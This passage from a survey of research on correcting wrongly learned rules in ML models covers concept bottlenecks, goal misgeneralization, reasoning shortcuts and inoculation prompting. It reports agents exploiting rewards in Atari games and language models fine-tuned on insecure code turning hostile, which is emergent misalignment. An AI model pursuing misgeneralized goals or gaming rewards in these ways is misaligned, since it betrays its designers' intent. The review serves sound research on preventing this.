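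The method also depends heavily on the generator. On the cancer images, three other generators left accuracy unchanged or lowered it.

### Whether people find the bugs

Simulated feedback uses information about which feature is the shortcut, or at least which answer is right. *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2021) reviewed 15 studies that used explanations to fix text-processing models. Real people gave the feedback in ten studies, and programs simulated it in four. Most of the models were simple text classifiers. Only two studies used pretrained language models, which were small by current standards.

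In one study, researchers showed crowdworkers the words that had most influenced a classifier's decisions about ten posts from online newsgroups. The workers picked out the words that should not have mattered. The researchers deleted those words from the training data and retrained the classifier, which generalized better after each of three rounds.

People were less successful with subtle bugs. One debugging system worked better on gender bias in an abusive-language detector than on a product-review classifier applied to a new type of product. The system explained the model as a whole, which can hide details. Explanations of single predictions show more detail, but someone has to read a great many of them.

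*Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) measured the quality of people's corrections directly. In the study, 713 people saw blurred photographs, each with a box that supposedly marked the face an image classifier had found. They had six seconds to confirm the box or move it. The classifier was fictitious, so the researchers could control its errors.

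When the box was in the wrong place, participants' corrected boxes covered 69 per cent of the face on average. When it was already in the right place, the average was 80 per cent in one experiment and 84 per cent in the other, so people sometimes moved a correct box away from the face. They did much better on easy images (about 88 per cent) than on hard ones (62 to 66 per cent). Such errors may matter more for some repairs than others. In Friedrich and colleagues' simulations, partial markings barely affected the input-gradient penalty on the digits but removed most of the benefit of counterexamples.

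Pesenti and colleagues mainly studied whether the order of the classifier's errors biases people. In an earlier study, people who saw a system succeed at first relied on it too much, while those who saw early failures underestimated it. Pesenti and colleagues found only small effects. Within a session, people who met most of the errors early agreed slightly less with wrong boxes on hard images, with an overlap of 19 per cent compared with 24 per cent for the other groups. When people believed that the classifier had been updated between two sessions, its accuracy in the first session did not significantly affect how much they agreed with it in the second.

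Explanations affect whether people notice that a model has learned a wrong rule. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students the same sequence of predictions three times and asked whether the model had learned the correct rule. Without explanations, 35 per cent thought it had. That share rose to 65 per cent when the explanations settled on the correct rule and fell to 12 per cent when they did not. In a study of 106 people, Schramowski and colleagues also found that wrong explanations reduced trust even when the predictions were correct.

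However, people's impressions are a poor guide to whether a repair has worked. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026) had 107 people review a simulated face detector whose accuracy stayed at 80 per cent. On average, they thought it got worse over three rounds. Those who corrected the boxes it drew around faces judged the change more negatively than those who only said whether each result was right. The paper's summary also reports that correcting the boxes lowered trust and perceived accuracy, but neither difference was statistically significant in this experiment. In a text classification task, where the choice of relevant words is partly a matter of opinion, people thought the system was improving, although its accuracy also stayed constant.

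The participants in the face experiments knew that they were looking for a face, and Teso and Kersting had told their students the correct rule. Noticing a shortcut that nobody suspects is harder, and Ross and colleagues tried to make it easier by giving people several models to compare. Their program trains a network, marks the pixels that network relied on most as irrelevant, trains another network, and repeats. On the digits with grey patches, the second network was as accurate as one trained on clean images, even though no human had marked any pixels. But some of the later networks used the patches again, so a person choosing between the networks still has to recognise that the shade of a corner is a bad reason to classify a digit as a 3.

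## Correcting the concepts a model uses

Expert knowledge is awkward to express in pixels. A radiologist looks for bone spurs, not grey patches at certain coordinates. A *concept* is a feature that people can name and understand, such as a bone spur, the colour of a wing or the distance between two objects. If a model bases its predictions on concepts, people can check and correct those concepts instead of working with pixels.

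### From image to concepts to answer

In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) split a model into two parts. The first predicts a list of concepts from an image, and the second predicts the answer from those concepts. The concepts form a bottleneck because the second part has no other input.

One of their models graded arthritis in knee x-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. Another identified 200 species of bird using 112 concepts such as wing colour and beak shape. To train such a model, someone has to label each training image with its concepts as well as the correct answer.

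As a simplified example, suppose the second part calculates the grade as 1.5 × narrowing + 1 × spurs. For one x-ray, the first part predicts 0.4 for narrowing and 0.9 for spurs, so the grade is 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5. A radiologist notices that what looked like a spur is a flaw in the image and sets the value for spurs to 0. The grade drops to 0.6 without retraining.

Koh and colleagues simulated the expert by copying the true concept values from the data. Correcting two concepts reduced the typical error in the arthritis grade from more than 0.4 to about 0.3. With birds, it took several corrections to make a large difference. The bird results are optimistic because the simulation assumes that experts never misjudge a concept and that all birds of a species look alike.

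Before any corrections, the best bottleneck models graded x-rays slightly better than an ordinary network, and one of them matched it with about a quarter of the training data. On birds, the ordinary network did better, with an error rate of 17.5 per cent compared with 19.9 per cent for the best bottleneck model.

The concepts also made the models somewhat less likely to rely on the background to identify a bird. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of background for training, then swapped the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63 per cent of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48 to 50 per cent. Several species share each concept, so a concept such as black wings appears against many backgrounds, which makes the background less useful for predicting it.

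But replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones slightly increased the error in the predicted arthritis grade when training had put much more weight on the grade than on the concepts.

### Corrections that last

Correcting a concept changes only one prediction. If the model mistakes a similar flaw for a spur in the next x-ray, the radiologist has to correct it again. Correcting concepts also can't help when the model detects a concept correctly but shouldn't be using it, such as when it classifies a bird as a duck because there is water in the background.

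*Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2025) lets an expert mark a concept as irrelevant to the whole task. The paper uses models that discover their concepts without concept labels. One model represents each concept by similar patches from the training images. Another scores images against written descriptions such as "beach" or "olive crown".

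Deleting the marked concepts may not be enough, because the remaining ones can contain some of the same information. The model may also have relied on the deleted concepts so heavily that it performs badly without them. Enouen and Galhotra's method, CBDebug, therefore deletes them and then changes the training data:

1. It records how strongly each training image shows the unwanted concepts.
2. It gives each image a weight, chosen so that the unwanted concepts no longer predict the answer.
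3. It mixes pictures of unwanted concepts into some of the images without changing their labels, then retrains the model.

To find the weights, the program makes a copy of the data and shuffles the answers, which breaks their link with the unwanted concepts. It then trains a classifier to tell the shuffled data from the original. If the classifier gives an image and its answer a probability η of coming from the shuffled data, the image's weight is

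$$u = \frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

Suppose the data contain 45 waterbirds on water, 5 waterbirds on land, 45 landbirds on land and 5 landbirds on water. Shuffling the answers gives about 25 images of each combination. For a waterbird on water, η is 25 / (25 + 45) = 0.36 and the weight is 0.56. For a waterbird on land, η is 25 / (25 + 5) = 0.83 and the weight is 5. With these weights, each group counts as 25 images, so the background no longer helps predict the type of bird. In the third step, the images with low weights are the most likely to change. An image of a waterbird on water might get a piece of bamboo.

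Six people marked unwanted concepts in models trained on bird photographs and on MetaShift, another set of images with a known shortcut. The table shows each model's accuracy on the group of images where it did worst.

| | Patches, birds | Patches, MetaShift | Descriptions, birds | Descriptions, MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 71.9% | 52.4% | 25.8% | 84.5% |
| Concepts deleted | 74.4% | 55.0% | 13.9% | 73.9% |
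| Deleted, then ordinary retraining | 72.5% | 53.3% | 33.2% | 84.4% |
| CBDebug | 79.4% | 57.3% | 51.9% | 89.3% |

Deletion alone harmed the models based on descriptions the most, probably because they started with only 10 to 30 concepts. With ordinary retraining, the models learned the shortcut again. The original bird model relied on concepts such as "beach", "lake" and "forest", and the retrained one used "water" and "bamboo" instead. After CBDebug, the most important concepts were parts of birds, such as "orange wings" and "blue upper tail".

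The size of the gains is uncertain. The 51.9 per cent in the table has a standard deviation of 16 points across the six sessions, and using the weights without the added pictures did slightly better, at 55.6 per cent. In a separate test on photographs of faces, a language model, instead of a person, marked the concepts. Accuracy on the worst group rose from 8.7 to 51.3 per cent, but average accuracy fell from 76.2 to 68.7 per cent. When CBDebug removes a concept, it also does so for every class, even if the concept is a legitimate clue for one of them.

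### The wrong paddle in Pong

A reinforcement learner can also use a bottleneck, but it usually needs to know how objects relate to each other as well as what they look like. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built agents called SCoBots that choose an action in three steps:

1. They list the objects on the screen, with properties such as type, position and size.
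2. They calculate relations from a fixed list of functions, such as the speed of an object or the vertical distance between two objects.
3. They choose an action based on these relations and properties. A small neural network first learns to do this by reinforcement learning, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow.

In a skiing game, for example, the tree might send the skier right because the left flag is more than 15 pixels away.

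The agents did not have to learn the first step, because they were given objects that a program had extracted almost perfectly from the game's memory. In one test, the researchers hid objects 5 per cent of the time and shifted their positions by a few pixels. This noticeably affected the agents in only one of nine games, but real object detectors may make other kinds of mistakes.

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to hit a ball past the opponent. Delfosse and colleagues examined the decision tree of a successful agent and found that it chose its move by the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The game moves the opponent's paddle to follow the ball with a slight delay, so the paddle's vertical position is almost perfectly correlated with the ball's (0.996). The opponent's paddle may even have been the more reliable guide, because the ball flickers.

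The researchers then made the opponent invisible while it kept playing. SCoBots and ordinary deep agents, which learn from the screen image, both fell to about the level of random play. Heat maps of the deep agents' decisions had highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looked sensible. The maps showed that the opponent's paddle mattered, but they didn't show that the agents were using it in place of the ball.

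A person can repair a SCoBot by removing concepts, which is called *pruning*. Removing only the vertical distance between the paddles might not be enough, because a neural network can recalculate it if it still receives both positions. Delfosse and colleagues instead removed the opponent from the list of objects. Agents trained without it scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong, compared with 17.2 for agents that could use it, and they could also play when the opponent was invisible. They won by hitting steep shots that the opponent struggled to return.

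### Rewards built from concepts

Concepts also make it easy to write extra rewards. A person picks relations *g* and gives each a coefficient α, which is positive to encourage the relation and negative to discourage it:

$$R^{\text{exp}} = \sum_g \alpha_g\, g$$

In Pong, a reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball helped a beginner agent hit a winning shot about every 820 steps instead of every 2,230. Agents trained with this reward also didn't depend on the opponent's paddle.

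In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey from monkeys. But punching monkeys earns more points than climbing, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. The agents had learned the game's reward correctly, but that reward favored the wrong behavior. The researchers added a reward for moving up and for moving along each floor in the direction that leads to the joey. Moving back along a floor cancelled the reward earned by moving forward, which avoids the bicycle's problem. With this added reward, the agents completed the level in every test, while deep agents and SCoBots without guidance did not.

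In Skiing, the skier has to pass between pairs of flags. The researchers first rewarded the agent for its position relative to the next two flags, but it learned to stop between them and collect the reward. Adding a reward for speed got it moving again.

The following table shows average scores in all nine games after 20 million frames of training. "Guided" SCoBots had pruned concepts and, in some games, extra rewards.

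| Game | Guided SCoBots | Unguided SCoBots | Deep agents | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 5,043 | 5,080 | 2,127 | 8,503 |
| Bowling | 137 | 107 | 102 | 161 |
| Boxing | 69 | 97 | 90 | 4 |
| Freeway | 32.9 | 32.8 | 33.6 | 29.6 |
| Kangaroo | 4,050 | 2,777 | 790 | 3,035 |
| Pong | 17.5 | 17.2 | 16.4 | 14.6 |
| Seaquest | 2,411 | 1,055 | 837 | 20,182 |
| Skiing | −6,530 | −23,004 | −23,004 | −4,336 |
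| Tennis | 0.0 | 2.4 | −0.9 | −8.3 |

Delfosse and colleagues conclude that SCoBots do at least as well as deep agents in every game, but the guided agents scored clearly lower than the deep agents in Boxing. The researchers had removed the boxers' previous positions from the concepts, which may have deprived the guided agents of useful information about movement. The comparison also favours SCoBots, because deep agents must learn to recognise objects from the screen. On an older version of the test software, deep agents scored 13,297 in Kangaroo, so the 790 in the table is far from the best they can do.

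### When concepts contain more than their names suggest

Pruning worked in Pong because the ball's coordinates came straight from the game's memory and described only the ball. When a neural network predicts the concepts, their values can also contain other information, which is called *leakage*.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, demonstrated leakage with handwritten digits. They trained one network to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", and a second network to classify the digit as odd or even from those two predictions. None of the images showed a 4 or a 5, so the true value of both concepts was always 0. The second network should therefore have done no better than guessing, but it was right 69 per cent of the time.

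This happened because the predictions were probabilities, not exact zeros. For an image of a 4, the first network might give 9 a probability of 0.03 and 0 a probability of 0.001, because a 9 looks more like a 4 than a 0 does. Small differences like this gave the second network information about the shape of the digit.

Leakage would lead anyone inspecting this model to conclude that being a 4 or a 5 affects its answers, even though no image contains either digit. It also makes corrections less reliable. If a person sets "is a 4" to exactly 0, the correction is accurate but removes information that the second network was using, so the answer may get worse. Deleting an unwanted concept can also fail if other concepts still carry its information.

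Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that ordinary training requires each value to predict its concept but lets it contain other information too. They add a penalty for variation that the concept doesn't explain. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty pulls the value towards 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. If two x-rays with bone spurs have values of 2 and 4, both move towards 3, so the difference between them can no longer carry hidden information. Rounding every prediction to yes or no is simpler, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can reveal a lot about an image.

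*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that strictly preventing leakage lowers accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, as it usually is. For example, a model can't identify reptiles reliably if nobody listed scales. On a bird task with only 22 concepts, a strict bottleneck model was right 47.6 per cent of the time, compared with 73.3 per cent for a model with 500 additional unlabelled values.

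Such a model may ignore corrections, because it can get the same information from its extra values. To address this, Espinosa Zarlenga trains it to predict the answer both with all the concepts set to their true values and with its own predicted values. After this training, the model became more accurate as a simulated expert corrected its concepts. On average, it also shared 4.3 of its five most important concepts with the strict model, compared with 2.0 without this training.

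In practice, people will correct only a few concepts. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo et al., 2026) shows that this can make the model's answer worse even when every correction is right. Suppose a model that grades arthritis often overestimates bone spurs, which raises the grade by 1, and has learned to subtract 1 elsewhere to compensate. If a radiologist corrects only the spurs, the model still subtracts 1, and the grade is 1 too low.

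Verghese and colleagues tested models with 50 bird concepts, correcting them one at a time in 512 orders. With Espinosa Zarlenga's training method, correcting all 50 lowered the error. But in 91.2 per cent of the orders, the error rose above its starting level at some point. Adding a penalty for corrections that increase the error reduced this share to 51.4 per cent and made the remaining increases much smaller, with almost no change in accuracy.

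Checking for leakage before relying on corrections can therefore help users. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) introduced two scores, one for leaked information about the answer and one for leaked information about other concepts. The scores strongly predicted how models responded to corrections. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) uses a simpler test, which shuffles the concepts. A model that depends on their meaning should then do no better than chance. One existing model that learns without concept labels leaked strongly, because its last layer could identify the answer from the exact concept values.

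### Patches written in ordinary language

A person can also write a correction in ordinary language, without identifying any concept inside the model. *Fixing Model Bugs with Natural Language Patches* (Murty, Manning and colleagues, 2022) uses such corrections, called *patches*, on a program that classifies reviews as positive or negative. Each patch is an if-then sentence, such as "If food is described as bomb, then food is good".

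One part of the system estimates the probability *g* that the patch applies to a review. Another part makes a new prediction *I* using the information in the patch. The system then combines this with the original prediction *f*:

$$\text{new prediction} = g \times I + (1-g) \times f$$

Suppose the original model gives "The tacos were the bomb" a 0.2 probability of being positive. If *g* is 0.9 and *I* is 0.95, the new probability is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.875. For a review about police finding a bomb in the restaurant, *g* might be 0.02, so the prediction would hardly change.

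The system learns how to use patches by training on artificial examples, before anyone writes a real patch. The examples contain invented words such as "zubin" and "wug", which mean something good in one example and something bad in another. The system can't memorise what these words mean, so it has to use the patch. Developers can later add or remove patches without retraining the system.

The next table compares these patches with text-matching rules and with simply placing the patch in front of the review.

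| | Reviews that mention stars | Reviews with slang | The same words used literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.1% | 89.1% | 100% |
| Text-matching rules | 92.7% | 91.9% | 88.1% |
| Patch placed before the review | 90.8% | 85.2% | 70.1% |
| Patching system | 94.5% | 93.2% | 100% |

Current language models follow written instructions much better than the 2022 model, so placing a patch before the text would probably work better today.

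Murty and colleagues also compared patches with retraining on labelled reviews. Retraining needed more than 100 labelled examples to match the patches on reviews that mention stars. For slang, 16 examples were enough, but retraining made the model worse at recognising the same words in their literal sense.

The system was weakest at deciding when a patch applied. In another task, a model had to decide whether a text described two people as married. Seven patches together raised its F1 score from 65.5 to 72.9, but six of them lowered the score when used alone, because the system applied them where they didn't belong. With all seven available, it could choose the one that fitted best. The system can use only one patch at a time, so it can't combine "caviar is a kind of food" with a rule about food.

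*Training-Free Human-in-the-Loop Anomaly Detection via Memory Bank Correction* (Abbas, Abbas and Adhikari, 2026) studies a program that looks for defects in factory products by comparing their images with a stored collection of normal patches. When an engineer says that a flagged product is normal, the program adds the product's unfamiliar patches to the collection and stops flagging similar ones. When the program started with ten normal samples, these corrections typically closed 66 per cent of the gap between it and a program with full training data. The researchers simulated the engineer with the true labels, and they note that wrong labels do the most damage when the collection is small.

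## Why learners still acquire wrong rules

Engineers correct a defect detector after seeing it make a mistake, but many wrong rules cause no mistakes during training, so nobody corrects them. Training compares rules only by how well they fit the learner's experience and the human input, so it can't distinguish a right rule from a wrong one that fits both equally well.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) describe this selection in general terms in *Goal Misgeneralization*. (This is not the Shah who studied COACH.) Two settings of a network's weights can score equally well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere. Which one training finds depends partly on chance, such as the random starting weights, and partly on the learning method's inductive biases (its built-in preferences for some rules over others).

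Human input can therefore prevent a wrong rule by contradicting it or by making training less likely to settle on it. Input that does neither may still speed up learning. Suppose the blue doors in the robot's building also have exit signs above them, and only the signs matter. The other doors are red and have no signs.

| | "Take the blue door" | "Take the door with the sign" |
|---|---|---|
| Training rooms, where the blue door has the sign | Right | Right |
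| Advice: "In the third room, go left" (a blue door with a sign) | Fits | Fits |
| Advice: "If the red door has the sign, take the red door" | Conflicts | Fits |
| New building, where the red doors have the signs | Wrong | Right |

The advice about the third room is true, and it cuts the average wait for the first success from 16 attempts to eight by leaving three doors to guess instead of four. But it fits both rules, so the robot can still learn to go by colour. The advice about red doors saves no attempts in this building, because no red door here has a sign, but it excludes the wrong rule if training checks the robot's policy against the advice in situations the robot hasn't met. A learning curve would make the advice about the third room look better.

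### The coin at the end of the level

In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When they moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level, still avoiding the obstacles skilfully. The reward was correct, unlike the badly designed bonus in the example of the bicycle that rode in circles.

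In training, the agent could earn the full reward by following any of the rules "get the coin", "run right" or "reach the wall". The researchers tested which of the last two it had learned by letting it pass through the wall. In all 114 cases where it got that far, it kept running right. But the agent's critic, which estimates how good a situation is, gave the highest value to standing at the wall, and a coin made no clear difference to its estimates. The critic and the part of the agent that chooses actions had therefore learned different wrong rules from the same correct reward.

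An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it sometimes, which can hide the problem. In *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent got the moved coin in 59 per cent of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.5 per cent. The small difference may only mean that the standard agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly improved the agents' behaviour. An agent that missed all of those coins would have lost only 2 per cent of its reward, but these were the only levels where it could run to the end and miss the coin. The other levels varied a great deal in layout and obstacles, which taught the agents to handle new obstacles but didn't help them identify the goal, because the coin was always in the same place.

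A few exceptions to a wrong rule are not always enough to keep agents from learning it. In a maze game where a mouse had to find cheese in the top right corner, agents learned to go to the corner rather than to the cheese. When the researchers scattered the cheese over a small region around the corner, the agents still relied on location, and they kept doing so until the region was quite large.

A wrong rule can also be easier to learn than the right one because it leads to reward more often. In another maze, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up a key. There were twice as many chests as keys in training, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent still made detours to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Adding a bonus for each key to speed up learning would probably have made this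 worse.

### Following a bad guide

Shah and colleagues studied an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in a three-dimensional world, in an order that changed every episode. The agent received a reward for each correct sphere and a penalty for each wrong one. During training, it was often accompanied by a programmed expert that visited the spheres in the correct order and sometimes disappeared partway through. The agent learned to follow the expert and remember the order, and usually got it right on the first try.

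The researchers then replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in a bad order. The agent followed this partner too and collected one penalty after another, even though it could see its past rewards. It did far worse than an agent that moved at random. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck and lost much less reward than when it skilfully followed the partner to the wrong places.

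Like a good demonstration, the expert had saved the agent a lot of exploration. But because the expert was never wrong, "visit the spheres in the right order" and "follow your partner" led to the same spheres whenever the expert was present. The agent received no direct reward for following, although part of its training required it to predict its partner's location. The agent's original developers suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it would learn when a partner is worth following.

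Written examples can leave the same kind of gap. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a large language model from 2021, ten sample dialogues about evaluating expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6. In each dialogue, the computer asked for the values of two unknowns and then gave the answer. When the expression was 6 + 2, Gopher asked "What's 6?" All ten examples fitted the rule "ask at least one question before answering". The prompt also contained an instruction to give the answer once all the values were known. This conflicts with that rule, but the examples evidently outweighed it. Current models follow instructions much better and would be unlikely to make this mistake.

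### Right decisions from mistaken concepts

Logical rules can exclude many wrong outputs but still allow mistaken concepts. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, give the example of a self-driving car. A network looks for pedestrians and red lights, and a fixed rule makes the car stop if it finds either. The training labels show only whether the car should stop. A network that reports every pedestrian as a red light still gets every decision right, so a penalty such as semantic loss doesn't correct the mistake. The researchers call this a *reasoning shortcut*. If someone reuses the network in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance won't stop for pedestrians during emergencies.

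Their method for counting reasoning shortcuts shows how little the rule excludes. There are four possible situations: no pedestrian and no red light, only a pedestrian, only a red light, or both. The network must report the first correctly, because any other report would make the car stop. It can report each of the other three as "pedestrian", "red light" or "both" without affecting the decision. So 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 ways of reporting the four situations always lead to the right decision, but only one of them reports every situation correctly.

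The ambiguity comes from the rule. In *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025) compare this rule with one that gives a different answer in each of the four situations. With the second rule, a network that always answers correctly must also have the concepts right.

Reasoning shortcuts were common in the 2023 experiments, even when the training data covered every combination of concepts. In one task, networks had to decide whether three bits contained an odd number of 1s. For each of three training methods, Marconato and colleagues collected 30 networks with nearly perfect answers, and all 90 had learned a shortcut. In another task, adding two handwritten digits, 83 to 100 per cent had learned one, depending on the method. The share fell to zero in both tasks when the network had to read each bit or digit separately, because it could no longer adjust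 its reading of one item to suit the others.

The problem also appeared on real driving scenes with 21 concepts. A network trained only on the correct actions had an F1 score of 71.4 out of 100 for its actions but 39.4 for its concepts. Because the network also got some actions wrong, not all of its concept errors were shortcuts. But for some actions, it gave the same set of concepts for every scene.

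### Easier games and lower scores

Agents can learn wrong rules even in games that nobody designed to be misleading, as when they follow the opponent's paddle in Pong. To find out how common this is, researchers built HackAtari, a collection of Atari games modified by changing their memory as they run. One modification stops the cars in Freeway, a game in which a chicken has to cross a busy road. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) tested agents on about 30 variations of 17 games. Every type of agent did significantly worse overall on the variations than on the original games.

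Many variations make a game easier, so the researchers also tested about 130 people on 15 games, with one variation each. The people practised the original for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original and the variation for 15 minutes each. They scored clearly higher on the variation in 13 games, slightly lower in one and clearly lower in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variation was a different maze. IMPALA, the best of the standard deep agents, lost more than half its score in 10 of the 15 games, and the others lost more. SCoBots, which choose actions from named objects and relations, lost about 20 per cent overall, so concepts that people can inspect seem to help but don't prevent the problem.

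These 15 games can't show how often agents learn wrong rules, because the researchers chose variations on which most agents had done badly and people were likely to do well. People could also keep learning while they played the variations, but the agents couldn't.

A lower score also doesn't prove that an agent learned a wrong rule. The agent may not have learned what to do in an unfamiliar situation, like the one whose view was upside down. *HackAtari*, an earlier study by Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024), helps to separate these explanations because it also trained agents directly on the variations. The table shows average scores for a standard algorithm, PPO, and for small groups of at least three people.

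| Game and change | Agent, original game | Same agent, changed game | Agent trained on changed game | People, original game | People, changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway, all cars the same colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 | 21.7 | 29.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 4,592 | 6,149 |
| Frostbite, ice blocks stand still | 313 | 265 | 991 | 4,916 | 29,360 |
| Kangaroo, no monkeys or coconuts | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 2,344 | 12,200 |

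In Freeway, a car's colour doesn't affect how to avoid it, so the lower score suggests that the agent relied on colour. In Ms. Pac-Man, the agent may have memorised routes through the original maze. Agents trained on the changed versions of both games did well, so neither change made the game too hard to learn.

In Kangaroo, however, agents trained on the version without monkeys also scored 0, although people found that version much easier. With no monkeys to punch, the agents had no quick points to collect, and they never discovered the reward for reaching the joey at the top. The original agent's drop to 0 shows that it hadn't learned to climb to the top either, but the game's reward favours punching, which explains this without a wrong rule.

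### When one shortcut replaces another

When a person excludes one shortcut, the learner can still use any other feature that predicts the labels, as when "water" replaced "lake" in Enouen and Galhotra's bird classifier.

Correcting one shortcut can even make another stronger. Suppose a model tells 7s from 3s using three clues that always agree in training: the digit's shape, a grey patch and a dark corner. Each clue is 1 for a 7 and −1 for a 3. The model needs a total weight of 3 to fit the labels well, and a penalty for large weights spreads this evenly, so each clue gets a weight of 1. A person then marks the patch as irrelevant. Its weight falls to 0, and the weights on the shape and the corner rise to 1.5 each to keep the total at 3.

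The repaired model does better when the patch is misleading. For a 7 with the patch of a 3, the total rises from 1 − 1 + 1 = 1 to 1.5 + 1.5 = 3, and the probability of a correct answer from 0.73 to 0.95. But the person's correction, though right, makes the model worse on a 7 with the normal patch and a misleading corner, where the total falls from 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 to 1.5 − 1.5 = 0 and the probability from 0.73 to 0.5.

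Extra training can likewise rule out one reasoning shortcut but leave another. Marconato and colleagues' 2025 overview considers a network that learns to read digits from only two examples, a 4 and a 5 that add up to 9, and a 3 and a 2 that add up to 5. The network could read 2 as 4, 3 as 1, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, and still get both sums right. Also training it to say whether the first digit is larger would exclude this reading, because 3 is larger than 2 but 1 is not larger than 4. However, the network could still read 2 as 1, 3 as 4, 4 as 3 and 5 as 6, which fits both the sums and the comparisons.

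The overview recommends asking for the sum and the product instead, and states that this leaves only the correct reading. But the network could still swap 4 with 5 and 2 with 3, which changes neither the sums nor the products. Asking all three questions rules out that swap too.

The 2023 experiments, which used other pairs of digits, confirm that adding a second question can help a lot. One method's F1 score for reading the digits was 0 when it learned only sums, 37.6 when it learned only products, and 99.8 when it learned both.

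### Same data, different instruction

Adding questions or examples changes the evidence a model learns from. *Inoculation prompting*, which two groups introduced in 2025, keeps the training answers the same and changes only the accompanying instruction. The new instruction explicitly asks for the behaviour the designer doesn't want the model to learn.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits. When they added the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it after training, the model almost never answered in Spanish but still often used capitals. When the instruction was to use capitals instead, the model almost never used them but still often answered in Spanish.

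With the instruction, two rules fit the answers: "always speak Spanish" and "speak Spanish when told to". The model already follows the second rule, so it has little to change. Suppose it gives a Spanish word a probability of 0.01 without the instruction and 0.95 with it. Training pushes the probability up in proportion to its distance from 1, which is 0.99 without the instruction and 0.05 with it. The instruction doesn't make the capitals any more likely, so the model still learns them.

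Tan and colleagues' test with invented characters supports this explanation. An instruction that depended on an invented fact, such as "Bob" speaking Spanish, worked only after the model had learned that fact.

The method also works on broader traits. Models trained to write insecure code can become hostile in unrelated conversations, which researchers call *emergent misalignment*. Training with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this on three datasets, while the models still learned the narrow behaviour in the data.

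The other group (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on a shortcut in *Inoculation Prompting*. They trained a model to rate restaurant reviews from 0 to 4, using data in which reviews that mentioned ambience were always rated 3 or 4 and the others were always rated lower. The test reviews reversed this pattern. Instructing the model during training to give higher ratings to reviews that mentioned ambience recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shortcut. Vague instructions worked less well, and instructions that named the wrong feature, such as food, worked much worse, so the designer has to know what the shortcut is.

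An instruction's wording can matter in unexpected ways. In a test of models that agree too readily with users, an instruction to behave as if the user's solution was right lost much of its effect when Wichers and colleagues replaced "behave" with "respond".

*Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90 per cent in one company's reinforcement learning, but also describes several limits. The instruction can push a reinforcement learner to explore bad strategies, and it can suppress behaviour that the designer wanted to keep. The model also retains the unwanted behaviour and learns to show it under certain conditions. Prompts that share keywords with the training instruction, or even negate it, can trigger the behaviour.

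The method also fails if the model can't or won't follow the instruction. Riché and colleagues trained a model on French answers written in a cipher, hoping it would learn French but not the cipher. An instruction to use the cipher had little effect, because the model wasn't able to use it. They then trained a small set of extra weights to produce the unwanted behaviour, attached these weights during the main training and removed them afterwards. This let the model learn French without reliably learning the cipher.

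In tests, the simplest version of these extra weights created fewer unexpected triggers than an instruction did. But in a wider comparison of nine training tasks, models trained with this version also learned less of the wanted behaviour on average. Those results varied too much to show how large the overall advantage is.

### What each remedy excludes

We can compare several remedies in the self-driving car example by counting how many ways of reporting the four situations still fit the training data.

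| Training data and design | Ways that fit |
|---|---|
| Images never show a pedestrian and a red light together | 36 |
| Images show all four situations | 27 |
| All four situations, with labels for pedestrians | 4 |
| All four situations, with labels for pedestrians and red lights | 1 |
| All four situations, with each concept read separately | 1 |

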